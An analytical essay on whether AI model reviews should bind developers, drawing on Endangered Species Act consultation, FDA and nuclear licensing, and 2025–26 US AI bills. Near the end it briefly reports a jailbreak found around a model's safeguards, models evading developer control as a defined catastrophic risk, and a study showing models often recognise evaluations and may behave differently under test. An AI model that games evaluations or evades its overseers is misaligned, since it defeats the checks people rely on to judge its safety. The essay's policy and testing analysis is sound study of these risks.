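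### Better plans or reluctant reviewers

Two jeopardy findings in more than seven years could mean that consultation works well. Agencies know what the biologists will object to, so they may fix their plans early. The low number could also mean that the biologists avoid findings that would cause a political fight.

Ya-Wei Li, one of the 2015 study's authors, mostly favours the first explanation. In testimony to Congress, Li said the FWS worked with agencies to reduce the effects of projects and avoid a jeopardy finding. The procedure encourages this because the biologists can suggest changes during informal consultation, the stage at which 92% of the cases in the study ended. In an example from NMFS's records, a federal rule set numerical standards in advance for fishery plans affecting some protected salmon and related trout. Fishery plans later led to fewer jeopardy findings than expected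 for several of these fish.

But better plans do not easily explain why the two wildlife agencies find jeopardy at such different rates. NMFS found it in 1.5% of its formal consultations and the FWS in 0.03%, about one-fiftieth the rate, although both apply the same law and negotiate with acting agencies. Some of the gap probably arises because NMFS often assesses separate populations of the same fish, and a project can more easily endanger a small population than a whole species. NMFS also handles fewer cases, so it may have more time to prepare an adverse finding that will survive in court. Reluctance at the FWS to find jeopardy could explain some of the rest. Malcom and Li wrote that their results raised questions about whether consultation was protecting species adequately.

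The biologists may also miss harm that builds up gradually. *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms* (Owen, 2012) draws on a review of more than 4,000 biological opinions and interviews with agency staff, and describes the effect of the Act's ban on ruining critical habitat as contested. Suppose 100 projects each destroy 0.5% of the habitat that remains. A biologist could reasonably find each loss too small to matter, yet together they would destroy about 39% of the original habitat. The rules require biologists to count past damage when they assess a new project, but that helps only if they are willing to find that the hundredth project's small contribution is too much.

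A case on the Columbia River shows how a reviewer's assumptions can hide harm. NMFS treated the general operation of federal dams as part of the existing environment and assessed only the effects of proposed changes to that operation. Under this method, a small improvement looks harmless even if the dams are already killing too many salmon. Ibrahim (2026), in *Endangered Species Act Evolving*, reports that a federal court rejected the method in March 2026 because the government could choose to run the dams differently. The case is now on appeal.

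The statistics are also a poor measure of the burden consultation imposes. Lawyers at Nossaman, a firm that advises developers and water and energy companies, accepted Malcom and Li's numbers but objected to the conclusion that section 7 imposes little burden. They pointed out that a short consultation can be expensive, and that the government collects no data on what compliance costs. An alternative can also burden people without stopping the project. High Country News reports that after a 2008 jeopardy finding for the delta smelt, a small Californian fish, farmers at times received less irrigation water.

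Both explanations are probably partly true. To learn how much each one explains, researchers would need to compare first drafts of projects with the final versions and follow the species for years. An AI evaluator could make this easier by recording the model a developer first submitted, every change the developer made during review, and any harm that followed release.

### The pesticide dispute

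The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) handling of pesticides is the clearest example of an acting agency resisting consultation. Companies need EPA approval to sell a pesticide in the United States, so each approval is a federal action under section 7. For decades the EPA approved most pesticides without completing the required consultation. In 2002 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that it had broken the law by failing to consult about the effects of more than 50 pesticides on salmon and steelhead trout. In 2004 he restricted the use of many of them near salmon streams until the EPA complied.

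That August the EPA and the wildlife agencies adopted a rule that let EPA scientists decide, without the biologists' written agreement, that a pesticide was not likely to adversely affect a species. The agencies wrote that this would protect species as effectively as the normal procedure. The EPA had an argument for the rule, since it already collected a great deal of toxicity data and the wildlife agencies lacked the staff to examine thousands of approvals.

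In 2006 the same judge struck down the self-consultation part of the rule because the evidence suggested that it would leave species less well protected. He kept a provision that let the EPA draft an opinion for the wildlife agencies to review. NMFS's later records support his concern, since the EPA was one of the agencies that tended to underestimate harm. The struck-down procedure still appears in the June 2026 edition of the regulations. In 2018 a draft House farm bill again proposed to exempt pesticide approvals from consultation.

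The court-ordered consultations did not settle the dispute. In November 2008 NMFS concluded that three common insecticides, chlorpyrifos, diazinon and malathion, jeopardised 27 of 28 protected populations of Pacific salmon and steelhead. It proposed no-spray strips up to 1,000 feet wide beside streams. The manufacturers refused the restrictions and sued. In 2013 a federal appeals court threw out the opinion because NMFS had not properly explained some of its assumptions, or why such wide strips were economically feasible.

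Part of the problem was that the EPA and the wildlife agencies measured risk in different ways. They asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, for advice. In 2013 it recommended a common method, but disagreement continued. Documents released in 2019 showed that FWS scientists had concluded in a 2017 draft that chlorpyrifos and malathion would jeopardise more than 1,200 species. Senior Interior Department officials had stopped the FWS from publishing the draft and told the scientists to make more use of data on where farmers actually spray.

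A new FWS draft in 2021 found that malathion would jeopardise 78 species. The final opinion in 2022 found that it would jeopardise none, after the manufacturers agreed to new restrictions on its use. The drop from 78 to zero fits the view that consultation improves plans, although environmental groups doubted that the restrictions were strong enough. The earlier drop, from more than 1,200 species to 78, is harder to interpret. Data on actual spraying can make an estimate more realistic, but political appointees had demanded the switch to such data after seeing a result that would have caused the government serious trouble.

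In 2022 the EPA acknowledged that it had met its Endangered Species Act obligations for fewer than 5% of its pesticide decisions. It has since begun restricting whole groups of pesticides to protect many species at once, before it completes individual consultations, which is probably a sensible response to the backlog. But the backlog also shows a weakness in the case for binding findings, because a finding can't bind an agency until the review takes place, and the EPA avoided most reviews for decades.

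### The rules since 2019

The executive branch can also change how easily the biologists reach an adverse finding by rewriting the regulations. The first Trump administration did this in 2019, and the Biden administration revised some of the changes in 2024. On 30 March 2026 a federal court in California struck down three provisions from 2019:

- A definition of a project's effects, which counted a consequence only if it would not happen without the project and was "reasonably certain to occur".
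- A definition of damage to critical habitat, which required harm to the value of the habitat "as a whole". Under this wording, serious local damage could look minor if the habitat was large enough.
- A rule that let biologists count an agency's promised protective measures without extra proof that the agency had bound itself to carry them out.

The court also rejected a 2024 change that dropped the wildlife agencies and left only the acting agency to request that consultation reopen. Ibrahim explains that the older versions of all four provisions apply until the wildlife agencies issue new ones.

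The two wildlife agencies had already proposed to do so in November 2025. *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025) would largely restore the 2019 rules, including the three provisions the court later struck down. It would also bring back a separate section on when an effect is reasonably certain, with more factors that can lead biologists to disregard a possible harm. And it would end the power, granted to biologists in 2024, to require an agency to compensate for accidental deaths by helping the species elsewhere.

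The agencies argued that the Act's text does not support the compensation power. They relied partly on a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That decision could also hurt the agencies when they readopt the 2019 definitions, because a court that thinks those definitions contradict the Act no longer has to defer to the agencies' reading.

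The final rule reached the White House for review on 22 July 2026 and was still there on 8 September, according to *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list from OIRA, the office that reviews regulations before publication. The rule seems not to have been published by early December. Ibrahim expects new lawsuits almost as soon as it is published. H.R. 1897, a bill that a House committee approved in March, would write several definitions into the Act itself and prevent biologists from requiring compensation during consultation.

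The disputed definitions would matter a lot in a similar AI law. A rule that counted only reasonably certain effects would exclude most catastrophic risks, because nobody can be reasonably certain that a terrorist will use a particular model. If the law accepted unproven promises, a developer could obtain a favourable finding based on safeguards it had not yet built.

### Whether any AI proposal copies section 7

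No prominent American AI proposal appears to copy the whole arrangement. OpenAI's blueprint makes evaluation compulsory but lets the developer ignore the result. The congressional bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models come closer to section 7's force, but section 7 leaves the decision with the party taking the action.

Since private AI releases need no federal permit, a literal copy of section 7 would mainly cover the government's own use of AI. Congress could, for example, require an agency to consult CAISI before giving a model control over part of the power grid.

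Of the parts of the consultation process, the search for an alternative would probably transfer best to a law that bound developers directly. Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights and CAISI finds that the model could help someone make a pathogen. CAISI might propose that the company offer the model only through its own servers, with filters and checks on who gets access to the biological functions. The company could still sell the model to most customers. If the whole purpose was to let anyone download and modify the model, there might be no alternative that achieved it, and the finding would amount to a ban.

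Congress could also copy the Act's legal protection. A developer that followed CAISI's conditions might receive limited protection from lawsuits over the risks CAISI had examined, and would lose it if it stopped following them. This would give companies a reason to cooperate even if CAISI could not block a release. The protection would have to be narrow, because a developer with broad immunity would have less reason to look for dangers that CAISI had missed.

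Enforcement would be harder to copy. Environmental groups can read a biological opinion and sue an agency that defies it, and the pesticide litigation depended on outsiders doing so. CAISI's most serious findings are often secret, so the public might never learn that a developer had ignored one. An AI law of this kind would need to give someone, such as an inspector general or a state attorney general, access to the secret findings and the power to take the developer to court.

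## The case for approval by the expert body: proposals to license AI models

Supporters of licensing want to bar developers from releasing a potentially dangerous AI model until a public body approves it. If that body disagreed with the developer or had not yet decided, the developer could not release the model.

The argument for requiring approval is that wrongly releasing a model can be harder to undo than wrongly delaying one. A regulator that holds back a safe model can approve it a month later, and the public loses a month of use. But nobody can recall the published weights of a model that can help design a pathogen. The argument is weaker for a closed model because its developer can switch it off, although that does not reverse any harm it has already done.

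Unlike consultation, licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the Endangered Species Act, biologists must reach a conclusion even when they lack data, whereas a licensing body can refuse an application because the developer has not provided enough evidence. Licensing also makes the expert body the decision-maker. The reactor safeguards committee has to persuade the NRC's staff or commissioners, but a licensing body with serious doubts can act on them itself.

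The history of drug regulation shows why the burden of proof matters. Until 1962 a new drug could go on sale in the United States automatically if the FDA did not object in time. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety data poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. When doctors abroad connected thalidomide with severe birth defects in late 1961, the drug was still not on general sale in America. Kelsey had not known that it harmed fetuses and could not have proved in 1960 that it was dangerous, so a rule that required her to prove it would probably have let the drug through. In 1962 Congress barred the sale of new drugs until the FDA approved them.

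### Whether an "FDA for AI" would work

Andrew Tutt made an early academic case for such an agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that lawsuits and criminal law would be poor ways to regulate complex algorithms, and wanted a specialist federal agency to review the most dangerous ones before sale.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They examined "approval regulation", in which a company must carry out a minimum of experiments and its licence depends at least partly on the results. They identified four ways in which frontier AI fits this approach poorly:

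- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance, but a model changes with further training and gains new abilities when someone connects it to other software.
- Nobody knows the odds of the worst harms, or even has a full list of them.
- Harm can spread well beyond the people who use the product.
- Several parties may share responsibility, since one company can train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it.

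Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval. They thought regulators could learn from other kinds of AI rules, and that better testing might solve some of these problems.

The first and last problems affect any review before release, because even a purely advisory report has to specify which version of a model it covers. The second problem weakens the comparison with drugs more. A clinical trial can estimate the rate of a side effect by giving the drug to thousands of people, but nobody can measure how often releasing a model leads to a pandemic, because that would require releasing it many times.

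Nuclear licensing is a closer model in this respect, since regulators judge a reactor mainly by analysing its design. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar system in which federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and require specific safeguards at each level. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. Companies would have to follow the rules for a model's hazard level even if nobody could calculate the chance of an accident, just as a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus has to follow the rules for its biosafety level. Officials would still have to decide which abilities put a model in which level, and whether the safeguards for that level are good enough.

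### From a licence to a disclosure rule, 2023–25

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework under which an independent body would license sophisticated general-purpose AI models. Developers would have had to test models before deployment and maintain programmes for managing risk and reporting incidents. OpenAI also supported licensing at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

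The two senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is more modest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, summarises it favourably in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Developers would have to give a new Energy Department programme detailed information about an advanced system, including its data, weights and architecture, before deploying it. The programme would evaluate these systems for dangers such as loss of control, but it could not refuse a release once the developer had complied.

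The bill puts off the question of licensing. It would give the department 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing, a new agency or nationalisation. MIRI regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as "a visibility bill at heart" backed by strong enforcement. The bill would let a developer release a model without anyone's consent, provided it published a report on the model by the day of release.

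The stick is in section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A private verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The process would then run as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
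2. The developer can request a hearing within the Commerce Department. It sees the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it.
3. The Secretary can issue a final order with written reasons. It expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington and then in the appeals court. Judges can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and it stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

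The burden of proof is on the Secretary to justify stopping the model, not on the developer as it would be under a licence. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would write most of the rules and license the verifiers. But the bill expressly lets the Secretary act without the Under Secretary's agreement, so the Secretary could reject a recommendation to stop a model, just as the FDA can reject a committee's advice.

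The verifiers would assess only developers that, over the previous three years, had both revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but had only $1 billion in revenue would not be assessed, though it would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. The Secretary could still stop its models, but would have less independent evidence for that decision.

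Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte, though she says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision keeps the private verifiers and a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

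### The proposals since September

On 11 September Reuters reported that Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026) relayed the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

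Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her principles in October. Under her plan, NIST would set standards, and government and private testers would examine models continuously. An aide told Roll Call that testing for biological and nuclear weapons risks might require national security testers, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Cantwell left enforcement for later negotiation, so her plan could develop into a licensing system or something much weaker.

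Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these proposals that clearly requires approval before release. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. He had argued in September that Congress could not let AI companies regulate themselves as social media companies had. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also praised placing independent monitors inside the companies. His bill relies on private verifiers for the evaluations, so the quality of the government's approvals would depend heavily on their work.

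The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before public release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs' office, Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, which is close to the reasoning behind a licence. But the draft does not appear to require formal approval for release once a model has been tested.

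Hashim and colleagues nevertheless considered SAFE the strongest of the three December texts. One reason was that CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A licence for public release would not cover such research. They thought the draft's biggest problem was that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

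| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who decides | What release requires | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy Department programme | Developer, after disclosure | Disclosure, but no approval | No refusal to appeal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary | No approval, but the Secretary can stop a model | Department hearing, then federal court |
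| Senate draft, September 2026 | Undecided | The government | No approval, but the government can block a model | Federal court |
| Cantwell principles, October 2026 | Government and private testers | Undecided | Compliance with NIST standards | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Commerce Department | No approval, but the government can block a model | Normally federal court |
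| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Private verifiers | Commerce Department | Approval | Normally federal court |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Testing and compliance with standards, and the Secretary can block a model | Normally federal court |

"Normally federal court" refers to the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets companies challenge most final agency decisions unless another law provides otherwise.

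Very few of these proposals would let an expert body make the final decision. In the FRONTIER and SAFE texts, specialists test the model, but a cabinet secretary decides whether to stop it. This keeps an accountable official in charge, as supporters of the FDA's advisory system would want. It also often allows a secretary who dislikes the experts' conclusion to let the model go ahead.

Many supporters of strict rules have not asked for licensing. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent evaluations, which Congress could enforce with fines or emergency orders.

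None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress. Democratic control would help Cantwell's plan, because she could return as chair of the Commerce Committee.

### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 used aviation testing as its model and supported a government power to block or reverse deployments. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

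The draft would make the government's power to stop a model hard to use. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. They would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, if it arose from one of a short list of causes. The department could not then stop the model on its own authority. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, and that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

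Critics in the AI safety movement objected to several parts of the draft:

- The judge would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
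- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.
- States could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

Hashim concluded that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, although he preferred its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints, but did not commit the company to dropping the requirement for a court order. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the promised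 revision.

The critics are right that Anthropic's draft is very different from aviation regulation. A new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it can carry passengers, and the agency can withhold that certificate without convincing a judge that the plane will crash. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on sale until the government won its case.

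But Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, because in June it had lost two models to an order that gave no specific reasons. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought this had made the company more afraid of rules aimed at itself than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. Congress could meet both concerns by letting the Commerce Department stop a model for a week or two on its own authority and requiring court approval for anything longer.

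### Overreach and political use

Opponents fear that a licensing body created for a few dangerous models would gradually extend its control to ordinary software. The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework gives this fear some support, since it would also have licensed models used in "high-risk situations" such as facial recognition, where the harms are serious but very different from those of a pandemic.

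A narrow statute can largely prevent this. The July FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it allows officials to raise that threshold but not to lower it, so the regulator could not extend the law to smaller models on its own. But if better methods let someone build an equally dangerous model with less computing, the law would not cover it until Congress lowered the threshold. SAFE carries the opposite risk because it gives CAISI broad power over how quickly capabilities grow.

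A power to license models is also easier to misuse politically than a power to stop them. A hostile official can hurt an applicant by doing nothing, and the delay may look like ordinary caution. To stop a model under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must sign an order, identify the danger, state what would end the order and send a copy to Congress within three days.

Even so, that bill leaves room for abuse. A provisional order could last 45 days, and no court could review it, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issued a final order. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. The 18-day Fable 5 shutdown would have fitted within that period. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but one well-timed order could do a lot of damage to a company in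 a competitive market.

The bill's best protection against a repeat of June 2026 is a clause that makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to set aside an order that ignored this rule. Officials might still avoid the rule by citing another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology. The court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real motive.

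Supporters of licensing can reply that their opponents' fears are mainly about who holds the power. The 2023 framework called for an independent body, whereas the later bills give the role to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the president can dismiss at any time. The danger that licenses will be refused for political reasons is therefore greater under MONITOR than it would have been under the 2023 framework.

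### Blame for mistakes

Economists have long argued that the FDA is too cautious because the public blames it more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful drug are easy to identify, while few people know that a delayed drug would have helped them. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, probably more strongly, because a single approval could lead to a catastrophe for which the official who signed it would be blamed.

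An example with invented figures shows what this could cost. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion of benefits and its worst accident would cost $1 trillion. Releasing it is worthwhile if the chance of that accident is below 1%. An official who expects ten times as much blame for a dollar of damage as for a dollar of lost benefit will approve the model only if the chance is below 0.1%. If the chance is 0.5%, the official refuses the model and the public loses an expected net benefit of $5 billion.

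The developer has the opposite bias. If it expects $1 billion of profit and can lose at most $10 billion, it gains on average from releasing the model at any risk below 10%. At a risk of 5%, it releases the model, and the public loses a net $40 billion on average. In this example, letting the cautious official decide is less dangerous than letting the developer decide.

Regulators also sometimes lean towards approval. The FDA approved eteplirsen and aducanumab against its advisers' votes, and patients and their families had campaigned hard for eteplirsen. AI developers have far more money than most patient groups, and officials who want the country to stay ahead of China may favour approval. Nobody can yet tell whether the pressure towards approval or towards caution would be stronger. Congress could reduce the pressure towards caution by requiring the regulator to publish an estimate of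 what the public loses from each refusal, which would make the people harmed by delay a little easier to see.

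## What an adverse finding about an AI model would have to establish

Someone has to estimate a model's danger before officials can weigh it against the model's benefits. Supporters and opponents of binding review disagree about whether AI testing can yet produce an estimate good enough to justify stopping a release.

Much depends on what the law asks the testers to prove. "This model is unsafe" is too vague to test or to appeal. A jeopardy finding under the Endangered Species Act is more precise, and each of its parts has a possible AI counterpart:

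| Part of the finding | Jeopardy finding | What an AI finding could say |
|---|---|---|
| Protected interest | A listed species | Human life, health and property |
| Harm threshold | An appreciable reduction in the species' chances of survival and recovery | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Required likelihood | More likely than not | More likely than not that the model has the dangerous ability, plus a stated lower chance that it leads to disaster |
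| Baseline | The species' condition without the project's effects | What the same people could do with tools they already have |
| Standard of evidence | The best scientific and commercial data available | Published test methods and reports of real incidents |
| Burden when evidence is thin | Biologists may not assume the worst | Testers must show the ability, and the developer must show that its safeguards work |

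### Whales, lobsters and missing data

Likelihood and burden of proof cause the most trouble, as a dispute over lobster fishing shows. By 2022 the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) estimated only 368 North Atlantic right whales were left. Fishing gear kills some of them, but investigators can seldom tell which country the gear came from, and NMFS believes most deaths go unseen. From 2010 to 2018, NMFS could trace only two deadly entanglements to the United States.

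NMFS filled the gaps with pessimistic assumptions and estimated that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade. It acknowledged that its model very likely overstated the chance of a declining population. Even so, it avoided a jeopardy finding by assuming that a plan to cut entanglements to near zero by 2030 would succeed.

The lobstermen sued and won on appeal. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, Ginsburg (2023) held that "likely" means more likely than not, and that biologists may not favour a species by choosing worst-case figures. The judge thought this practice "creates false positives" and noted that Congress says so when it wants extra caution, as in the Clean Air Act, which requires "an adequate margin of safety".

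*Turning Tides*, an article in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, objected that the ruling contradicts what legislators said in 1979 and prevents NMFS from using predictive models to assess jeopardy. The second objection seems too strong. NMFS can still make predictions with accepted scientific methods, and the court promised to defer to those predictions. But the agency has to use its best estimate, even when a mistake in one direction could lead to extinction.

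Ginsburg said that biologists must disregard an effect when nobody can make even a rough estimate of it, because the regulations counted only effects that were "reasonably certain to occur". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that test in its March 2026 ruling on the 2019 rules. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that biologists must consider effects that are likely but not reasonably certain, and may not ignore imperfect data when nothing better exists. They can leave out an effect only in extreme cases, such as when no data would support a credible projection.

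The change may be smaller in practice than it looks, because the older text the court restored still uses "reasonably certain" for indirect effects. National Law Review's *Court Resets Key ESA Section 7 Consultation Standards* (2026) reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service considers its current approach largely consistent with what it did before the order.

An AI law that copied the "more likely than not" standard would miss most of the cases it was meant to catch. A model with a 2% chance of causing a pandemic would pass. After the lobster ruling, Congress could not expect a court to interpret "likely" as a lower threshold, so it would have to write one into the statute.

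An adverse finding could rest on what a model can do rather than on what people will do with it. Testers can gather evidence about a model's abilities, but they have little basis for predicting whether a terrorist will use them. The expert body might therefore find that the model, with its proposed safeguards, would more likely than not enable someone with basic laboratory training to complete a step towards making a pathogen that they could not complete otherwise. Congress would decide in advance that this ability was dangerous enough to justify restrictions, without requiring proof that an attack was probable.

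### How AI laws describe the danger

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
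- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives copies most of this. It adds help with cyber weapons and counts help with any weapon only if that help "is not publicly available".

New York's RAISE Act began with a much stricter rule. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would remove the ban and bring the law closer to California's.

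The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on companies' own limits. Developers that sign it must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They define risk levels in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and may not proceed if the risk, allowing for a safety margin, is unacceptable. This gives a reviewer definite limits to check, but two companies can set different ones.

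The SAFE AI draft would leave what an adverse finding would have to establish largely to standards the government had yet to write. Under MONITOR, a regulator could presumably refuse approval without finding the model dangerous.

Most of these definitions come from disclosure laws. CSIS sees an emerging consensus among several American states and international approaches that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. A loose definition does little damage in a disclosure law because it usually leads only to a report. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same definition to decide when the Commerce Secretary may stop a model, which creates several problems.

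The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that definition covers any model that poses a material risk today, even if the disaster might be ten years away. A judge might read the phrase more narrowly, but neither developers nor officials could know that beforehand.

The FRONTIER Act also treats benefits inconsistently. Private verifiers weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, but the Secretary considers only the risk when making an emergency finding. A verifier could therefore correctly pass a model that the Secretary could lawfully suspend. A jeopardy finding also excludes benefits, but an exemption committee can consider them afterward. The Act has no such second stage.

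Under the "single incident" limit, 200 deaths would not count as a catastrophe if ten unconnected attackers each killed 20 people with help from the same model. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft of the Great American AI Act omitted this limit, but the July bill restored it.

The bill also leaves the baseline unclear. It excludes information that people can already find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot defend its model by showing that a rival gives the same answers. But if the rival is free to download, its help with a weapon is arguably already "publicly available", so the new model's help would not count. Congress should choose between these readings, because an open-weight rival may appear within months. Until then, testers could report two comparisons, one with ordinary internet research and one with the best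 model anyone can download.

### What the tests can show

Tests of hacking ability provide the firmest evidence, because a model either breaks into the target or fails. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. This proves that Mythos can complete the attack but gives only a rough estimate of how often it would, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, so the result does not establish that Mythos could break into a well-protected company's network.

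A failed attempt to elicit a capability from a model proves less than a successful one, since a better prompt or more computing time might change the result. The same is true of attempts to get around safeguards. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, yet Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower way around its safeguards. The two results are compatible, but a finding that the safeguards were "adequate" would have hidden the difference between resisting a universal jailbreak and resisting narrower ones.

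Biological risk is harder to test because the dangerous work happens in a laboratory. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections, and applied them as a precaution.

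Results from practical work were less alarming. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks that resembled steps in making a virus, with or without AI help. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group that used the internet alone. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

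On that evidence, a reviewer could not have found it more likely than not that mid-2025 models gave novices substantial practical help, nor could they have found that the models gave none. Later models may be more useful, and experts might gain more than novices. Such a trial also takes months, so a reviewer would usually have to rely on written tests, which may exaggerate the danger.

Loss of control is the hardest to assess, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

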